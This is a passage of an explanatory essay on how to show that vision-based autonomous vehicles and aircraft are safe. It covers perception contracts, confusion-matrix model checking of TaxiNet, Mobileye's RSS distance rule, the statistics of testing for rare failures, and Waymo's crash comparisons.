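If both conditions hold, and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. For the school bus, a contract could allow only the estimate (1, 1) when the car is within 70 metres of an active bus, and any estimate farther away. Engineers can check correctness without looking at images. A car at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres in a half-second reaction time and another 50 while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops 10 metres short of the bus. A contract that required (1, 1) only within 50 metres would be easier to satisfy, but the car would not stop in time.

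More complicated vehicles need more elaborate calculations. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents a method for systems whose estimates of their own position may be wrong, and applies it to a taxiing aircraft and to a rover that navigates with a neural network. For the rover, the method is meant to show that it stays out of forbidden zones even if an adversary chooses the errors in its vision-based estimates. This kind of worst-case analysis is the best reply to the objection that errors may share a cause, because it covers errors that all occur together as well as errors that occur at random.

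Conformance is harder to establish, because nobody can test every possible image. Li and colleagues instead sample states and environments and measure the share of outputs that fall within the contract. They use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. With probability 1 − δ, the true share is at least:

measured share − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of samples. Testers need about 15,000 samples to be 95% confident that the true share is no more than one percentage point below the measured one. The inequality assumes that the contract was fixed before anyone drew the samples, but the researchers' algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. A fresh test set would therefore give a more trustworthy figure.

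Even if the true share of estimates within the contract is 99%, the proof has a gap, because it requires every estimate to be within the contract. At ten estimates a second, that means one breach every ten seconds on average. A few breaches may do no harm, but the proof no longer covers the drive. Miao and colleagues ran into this problem when their list of possible states sometimes left out the true one.

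One reply is to claim safety in fewer conditions. Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps narrowing the range of environments until it finds either a contract that proves the requirement or a case that violates it. They tried it on an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out and on a drone that flies through gates. In both cases it identified conditions in which the system meets its requirement if the contract holds. It can also identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. An operator could then forbid camera landings when the sun is low. The narrower claim still rests on samples, but it excludes the conditions most likely to make it false.

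### Calculating risk from a confusion matrix

Probabilistic model checking gives the probability of an accident when the classifier sometimes breaks its contract, which the contract alone does not. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a picture from the aircraft to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing.

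The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and recorded the results in confusion matrices. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network's output was correct for 67.5% of images, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%. They then built a simplified model of the system in which the matrices replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate using the measured probabilities, applies the steering rule and moves the aircraft. A program called a model checker calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the line.

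Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. There is a 25.6% chance that TaxiNet gets the position right but outputs "left" for the heading. The controller then turns the aircraft to the right, which takes it off the line. There is now a 3.6% chance that TaxiNet outputs "centre" and "left" again, in which case the controller turns the aircraft further right, past the permitted angle. This sequence of errors alone causes about 0.9% of runs to fail within two steps.

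Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal activity for signs of a large error. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops retrying after too many failures in a row. On the roughly 82% of images that passed, the accuracy of the heading estimates rose from 70% to 76%. The model assumes that each new image has an independent 82% chance of passing, so ten failures in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, though, glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next.

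Lighting mattered a great deal. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, made separate matrices for the bright and dark TaxiNet images. The network's heading estimates were right for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The table shows the highest probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

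| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix gives a risk ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct figure for the dark. An airport with only that figure might reject the system, when it would do better to use it in good light if a 3% risk were acceptable. Separate matrices also account for darkness as a shared cause of error, since it affects every picture in a stretch. Within each kind of lighting, the model still treats errors at successive steps as independent.

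Watson and colleagues also derived a limit for lighting that changes unpredictably. For *k* stretches in any order, the probability of failure is at most:

1 − (1 − 0.306)*ᵏ*

The limit is 52% for two stretches and 97% for ten, which is too loose to be useful. The researchers acknowledge that the limit is not tight and that the simplified models make all these probabilities rough. Here too, restricting the conditions helps. The same method gives a limit of about 10% for ten stretches if every stretch is bright and the aircraft starts in a favourable position.

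A loose limit is still correct, so the argument succeeds if the limit is below the acceptable risk. If the limit is above it, the result doesn't show whether the system is safe, and the company can either collect more data or narrow the claim.

The confusion matrices come from samples, so the calculation should allow for sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to do this with confidence intervals, but they could not analyse more than four steps within a two-hour limit. Cleaveland and colleagues also use confidence intervals, and their braking predictions cover longer runs.

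Their method divides the car's approach into stretches. Shorter stretches contain fewer images, which makes the intervals wider, but the detection rate varies more within longer stretches, and the predictions for the longest ones were quite loose. The intervals held up when the researchers used images recorded at 6 metres a second to predict braking from 20 metres a second. Their proof assumes that a fitted curve captures how much the detection rate varies within each stretch. This assumption largely held in their experiments, but they left a theoretical study of it for later.

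### Mobileye's safe distances

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its safety argument on a similar separation. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

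*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the car's own speed and *u* the speed of the car in front. The car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than *B*. If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with *ρ* = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 56.5 metres.

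A car that keeps this distance and brakes as required will not hit the car in front, as long as the assumed limits hold. Mobileye can therefore use a proof to support the premise that the rule is safe when applied to true facts, and test the sensors separately. The 2017 paper counts a sensing error as safety-critical only if it makes a dangerous situation appear safe or a safe one appear dangerous. To reduce testing, it proposes using several sensing subsystems that fail almost independently, so that testing each on about 100,000 examples could replace testing the combination on about a billion. The smaller tests would not be enough if the subsystems fail together, as a camera and a lidar might in heavy snow.

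Critics object that the proof depends on facts the car may not know. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that braking depends on the road surface, the slope, the curve of the road and the condition of the vehicle, any of which may change while the car is braking. If the car above is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the car in front still has dry road, the minimum distance rises to 117 metres. A car that doesn't know whether there is ice must either leave that much room all the time or estimate the road's grip, another quantity its perception system can get wrong. The proof is still valid, but its braking limits now depend on perception.

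RSS also aims to ensure only that the car never causes an accident for which it would be to blame, given assumptions about how other people can reasonably be expected to behave. If a child runs into the road faster than the assumed limit, a car that obeys every rule may hit the child. The rule did not fail by Mobileye's standard, but this is a specification error if the standard is that traffic must not hit children. The safety case has to make clear which standard its proof meets.

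### Conditions that differ and hazards nobody listed

The premise that test conditions match the conditions of use often gets little attention. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers on vehicles, robots and other computer-controlled machines. They explain that a guarantee proved for a model applies to the real machine only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. The papers often left their assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly, and a safety reviewer can't test an assumption that isn't stated.

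Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples from the conditions of use, and that those conditions never change. The difference between 3% and 55% in the later TaxiNet results shows how much depends on these assumptions.

A company can also test the premise directly, with a check on new data like the one Peper and colleagues built. The check supports the claim that, with a stated confidence, the new environment falls within the model's ranges, and that if it does, the vehicle is safe with a separately stated probability. However, their guarantee for new environments applies to the lowest score of any state, not to the median they reported. States with little data can get misleadingly low scores, so a company that wanted the guarantee would need plenty of data for every state in each new city.

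No test of the listed hazards can show that the list is complete. ISCaP includes a residual term for hazards missing from the list, but Salay and colleagues left its value open in their case study, so the final result is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ plus an unknown number. They suggest starting from the 0.6% of reported crashes that fall outside the federal list of scenarios, but that is a share of crashes, and a company would first have to convert it into a rate. The share would also grow as the cars improved. If a driverless car avoided 99% of the listed kinds of crash and none of the others, the others would make up 38% of the remaining crashes.

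Some hazards arise only from how parts interact, as when a new predictor apparently made Waymo's old ranking of rules dangerous near school buses. A developer who changes one part therefore has to check which claims about the other parts relied on it, which reduces the convenience that made the argument attractive.

The usual reply is that a hazard list doesn't have to be perfect at the start, because developers can add each new kind of incident and use the rate at which new kinds appear to estimate how many remain. That is reasonable for a car on a limited trial with a safety driver, but much less so if the first incident of a new kind is likely to kill someone.

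### Systems with no predicates to test

The most basic objection is that some designs use a single neural network to turn images directly into steering and braking. These designs have no *p̂*, so there are no error limits for a classifier to meet.

Part of the argument still holds, because testers can record how often the car's actions depart from the true-fact verdict. The bound on harm described earlier needs only that rate and the risk of obeying *R*. Testers can then judge the car by the rule, even though it isn't written into the software. But the company can no longer test and replace parts separately. Every retraining may change both what the network detects and how it responds, so the company has to repeat all its tests of the network's behaviour each time.

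A newer approach models the camera instead of the predicates and does not require the controller to estimate a predicate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned "perception surrogate" to generate the observations a vehicle could receive in a given physical state. The method divides the possible starting states into cells and first simulates many samples from each cell to look for failures. It also calculates limits on every observation the surrogate could produce, every action the controller could take in response, and every state the vehicle could reach as a result.

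However, these limits cover only observations that the surrogate can generate. If it never generates a school bus with the sun directly behind it, a proof of safety does not apply to that scene. Perception contracts have the same difficulty, except that here testers have to show that the surrogate's images cover those of the real camera.

Developers can also give the network extra outputs, such as "school bus ahead" and "signals active", and test those like any other classifier. But the network may produce the right output and base its driving on something else, much as the models in Zhou's excavator tests apparently had the worker's distance and still gave the wrong answer. Engineers can check for this by changing the internal values behind an output and rerunning the scene. If the car brakes when they switch "signals active" from 0 to 1, the output at least reflects something that affects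 the car's driving. If nothing changes, the accuracy of that output is no evidence that the car will stop.

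## What testing the whole system can and cannot show

A company can also test the finished car. End-to-end testing measures what the whole system does, or what harm results, without relying on claims about its parts. It can take place on public roads, on a closed track or in a simulator.

Testing the whole system works even if a single neural network drives the car, because testers don't have to decide where perception ends and the rule begins. It can also expose interactions that nobody listed. Separate checks of the predictor and the ranking could have missed the interaction in Waymo's August 2025 release, but a test of the complete car near school buses loading passengers might have caught it.

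Whole-system tests can also measure harm directly. A confusion matrix gives the number of needless stops, but not how often another driver hits the stopped car. Waymo's crash figures include these collisions, as well as any crash that follows a remote agent's mistake.

### Scoring by the rule or by the outcome

Testers can score the same drive in two ways. A compliance test compares the car's action with the true-fact verdict *R*(*p*). An outcome test records whether anyone got hurt, or how close the car came to hurting someone.

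A compliance test can't reveal a bad rule, because it scores the car against that same rule. Suppose a car meets 10,000 stopped school buses and obeys *R* at 9,900 of them. In 20 of those 9,900 encounters, the lamps turn off early and the car starts moving while a child is still in the road. The compliance score is 99%, and all 20 count as passes. An outcome test can expose them, but counting injuries may not be enough. If one in 100 such encounters injures a child, the expected number of injuries is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that the test records none. Testers would do better to count near misses, such as every time the moving car comes within two metres of a child. They would then need evidence of how often near misses turn into injuries. Even a test that records no injuries or near misses would not rule out reasoning shortcuts.

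### How much testing do rare failures need?

The main objection to outcome testing is statistical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is about one failure in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

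Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as engineers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, assuming that the observer knows nothing else about it:

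P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Claiming an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it didn't seems to be another long run without failures.

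Road safety is an easier target. In 2013, American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, which at 25 mph is about one death in 3.7 million hours. Even so, *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, found that test drives could not show whether self-driving cars met this target before they went on sale.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
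|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

All the figures use 95% confidence, and those in the last row also give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

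### The mileage that fleets have reached

Waymo has since collected far more miles by carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,024 for human drivers, and about three serious ones, compared with 58.

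The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but only if something touched the Waymo car, so the comparison omits a crash in which two drivers collide while swerving around a stopped Waymo car.

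The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers judged which of 736 reported crashes a reasonable person would have told the police about, and kept 22% of them. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure. The two analyses are not fully independent, since both rely on crash reports that the companies file with NHTSA.

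Waymo has answered the objection from 2016 for injuries. It has driven more than the 161 million miles needed to detect a 20% improvement, and the improvement is much larger than 20%. The objection still holds for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would cause about three deaths on average, with a 5.2% chance of none. So even a record with no deaths would narrowly fail to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is below that national rate. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes.

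Critics also question the baseline. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list, Koopman objects to comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo partly addresses this objection by adjusting for neighbourhoods, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see another limit, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

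Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types. This method covers every company that files reports, but it would miss a doubling in a company's crashes if every type doubled, because the mix would stay the same.

### What a good average can hide

NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, three months after Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles. The opening notice lists no crashes or injuries. Driving past a loading bus doesn't affect the crash rate unless the car hits someone, so a fleet can have an excellent injury record and still break the same safety rule repeatedly.

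Even the injuries might not stand out in a fleet's crash total. Suppose a fleet passes 200 loading buses a year and one pass in 1,000 injures a child. The fleet would injure one child every five years on average, but it might have 100 injury crashes a year. If the violations became ten times as common, total injury crashes would rise by about 2%. Koopman calls such concentrations of danger "risk hot-spots" and argues that they matter for public acceptance whatever the net failure rate. The term also covers cases in which a new technology moves risk from one group of people to another.

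The average leaves out some hazards. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe Waymo's cars are in the freeway construction zones where they had trouble in 2026. The cities in the comparison also get little snow.

A faulty software release can also be hard to detect from crash counts. Waymo's comparison pools all its releases because splitting the miles would make the results less certain. The faulty August 2025 release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles at the fleet's pace that autumn. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a normal release would have about 12 over that distance. Analysts would need to see at least 19 to say with 95% confidence that the release was worse. If it caused 50% more injury crashes than normal, they would have only about a 44% chance of seeing that many.

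### Carrying earlier miles forward

After a system update, assessors can use Bayesian statistics to give earlier evidence some weight, since discarding it all would be wasteful and counting it in full would be reckless. They state a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and revise it with the results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that specifying a complete prior usually means adding assumptions that nobody can justify. When failures are rare, those assumptions can affect the result more than the test data do.

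Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessors might state only that they are 90% sure the car meets an ambitious engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If a car drives *n* miles without a failure, the assessors can be at least this confident that its failure rate is no higher than a required limit *b*:

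θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Here ε is the failure rate set as the engineering goal, and θ is the assessors' confidence, before the test, that the car meets it. Suppose *b* is the 2013 human death rate and ε is a hundred times lower. With θ at 90%, the car must drive about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. With θ at 50%, it must drive about 273 million, almost the same as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior.

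A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. Under the least favourable prior, the car is then either nearly perfect or just worse than the limit, and a nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone. If the best conceivable rate is one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the requirement with θ at 90% rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, warn that when tests may not be independent, good results will eventually make assessors *less* confident that the system is reliable, unless they start with enough confidence. This is presumably because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests were all alike.

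Zhao and colleagues extend the method to new releases by using the assessors' joint beliefs about the old and new failure rates. For example, if the assessors are 95% confident that the old release met the limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the new release meets it too.

The 90% figure needs its own support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) doubts that developers can provide that support for machine-learned components, because they can't explain how the models work, and concludes that every version needs some road testing. A history of successful releases helps only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, an observer who began with no information should give the next attempt a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 safe releases in a row, that probability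 is about 95%, assuming release 21 resembles the others.

The failure records also need to show what type of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The type of failure can be hard to determine. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, investigators have to simulate the drive without the braking to find out whether the braking was necessary.

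### Which evidence supports which claim?

Tests of parts and tests of the whole car are good for different claims.

| Claim | Tests and analysis of parts | Tests of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is obeyed | Give a limit on violations, if every premise holds | Count violations directly, if testers know the true facts |
| The rule is adequate | Hazard analysis and simulation with true facts can find bad verdicts | Outcome tests can reveal harm, but compliance tests can't |
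| The new release is no worse | Quick for the part that changed, weak on interactions | Replayed scenarios are quick, while crash rates take many miles |
| The cause was X | Substitution tests can identify it | Show that something is wrong, but rarely what |

Whole-system testing best supports the claim that the system obeys the rule. Every encounter with a stopped school bus shows whether the system obeyed, so a few thousand encounters can establish a useful upper bound on the violation rate.

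It is harder to show that a rule is adequate. Outcome data can show that harm is rare under the rule, but a car may avoid harm because its other rules protect people or because its errors happen to cancel out. The argument for the rule therefore also needs simulations that give the car true facts, and an expert panel's judgment where outcomes are too rare to measure.

The easiest useful way to test the claim that a new release is no worse than the old one is to run both through the same simulated scenarios and examine every difference in their behavior. This doesn't require a reliable estimate of either release's crash rate. A company should choose scenarios that the change might affect, including ones the old release handled well.

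Crash totals are of little use for identifying a cause. If injuries rise after an update that changed both the classifier and the planning software, the total can't show which change was responsible. Running the new classifier with the old planning software, and the reverse, could show this.

### Checking predictions made from the parts

A safety case can combine the two kinds of evidence by predicting the whole car's behaviour from the analysis of its parts, then testing that prediction. Suppose the component tests imply that a car will depart from *R*(*p*) at no more than 3.1% of school buses. Over 1,000 encounters, the company should expect at most about 31 departures. If it finds 60, chance is a very unlikely explanation, so at least one premise is almost certainly false. For instance, the classifier may be worse on these roads than in its tests, or two parts may interact in a way that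 nobody modelled.

The company should write down its prediction before collecting the data, and should predict something that happens often. It would take years to check a prediction of four injuries in 100,000 encounters, but much less time to check one about departures, hard braking or near misses.

The kind of mismatch is a clue to its cause.

| Departures from *R*(*p*) | Harm or near misses | Where to look |
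|---|---|---|
| As predicted | As predicted | No sign of a fault, though errors may be cancelling |
| More than predicted | As predicted | Classifier, planning software or test conditions |
| As predicted | More than predicted | The rule, or the assumed danger of each departure |
| More than predicted | More than predicted | Replay the cases with true facts before blaming either |

A test that finds fewer departures than predicted is less informative. The prediction was an upper limit, so a result of ten in 1,000 is consistent with it even if one of the premises is wrong. The company could still use that result to tighten the limit, after checking that the test included enough snow, darkness and unusual buses.

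A mismatch should also affect the rest of the safety case. If the company used the same classifier tests to support its rule about pedestrians, that claim is now in doubt too. Replacing the predicted 3.1% with the observed 6% would hide that the company doesn't understand why the car behaved differently than predicted.

Similarly, Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide before deployment whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash comparison afterwards to validate that process. The published comparison is a coarse check because it pools all releases and has no separate category for school buses.

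### What standards and regulators ask for

Current standards call for more than a crash rate. According to Salako and Muhammad's summary, ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard on faults, requires evidence about individual software components in addition to integration tests. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on making convincing safety claims for parts that use AI. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, provides a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind a safety case.

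Some older industrial standards, such as IEC 61508 and EN 50129, give more weight to operating experience. According to Zhao and colleagues, they include statistical evaluation of operational testing or "proven in use" arguments. Such arguments work better for a railway signal that stays the same for years than for a car that gets new software every few weeks.

The safety-case approach in California's permit rules and the UN regulation of June 2026 lets manufacturers combine component tests with road results, but also leaves them to choose much of the evidence.

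American reporting rules require only part of the data an outside check would need. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their cars drove or whether a human was at the wheel. IIHS concludes that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. If companies also reported mileage for each software release and the number of encounters with school buses and construction zones, outsiders could test the companies' predictions as well as their averages.
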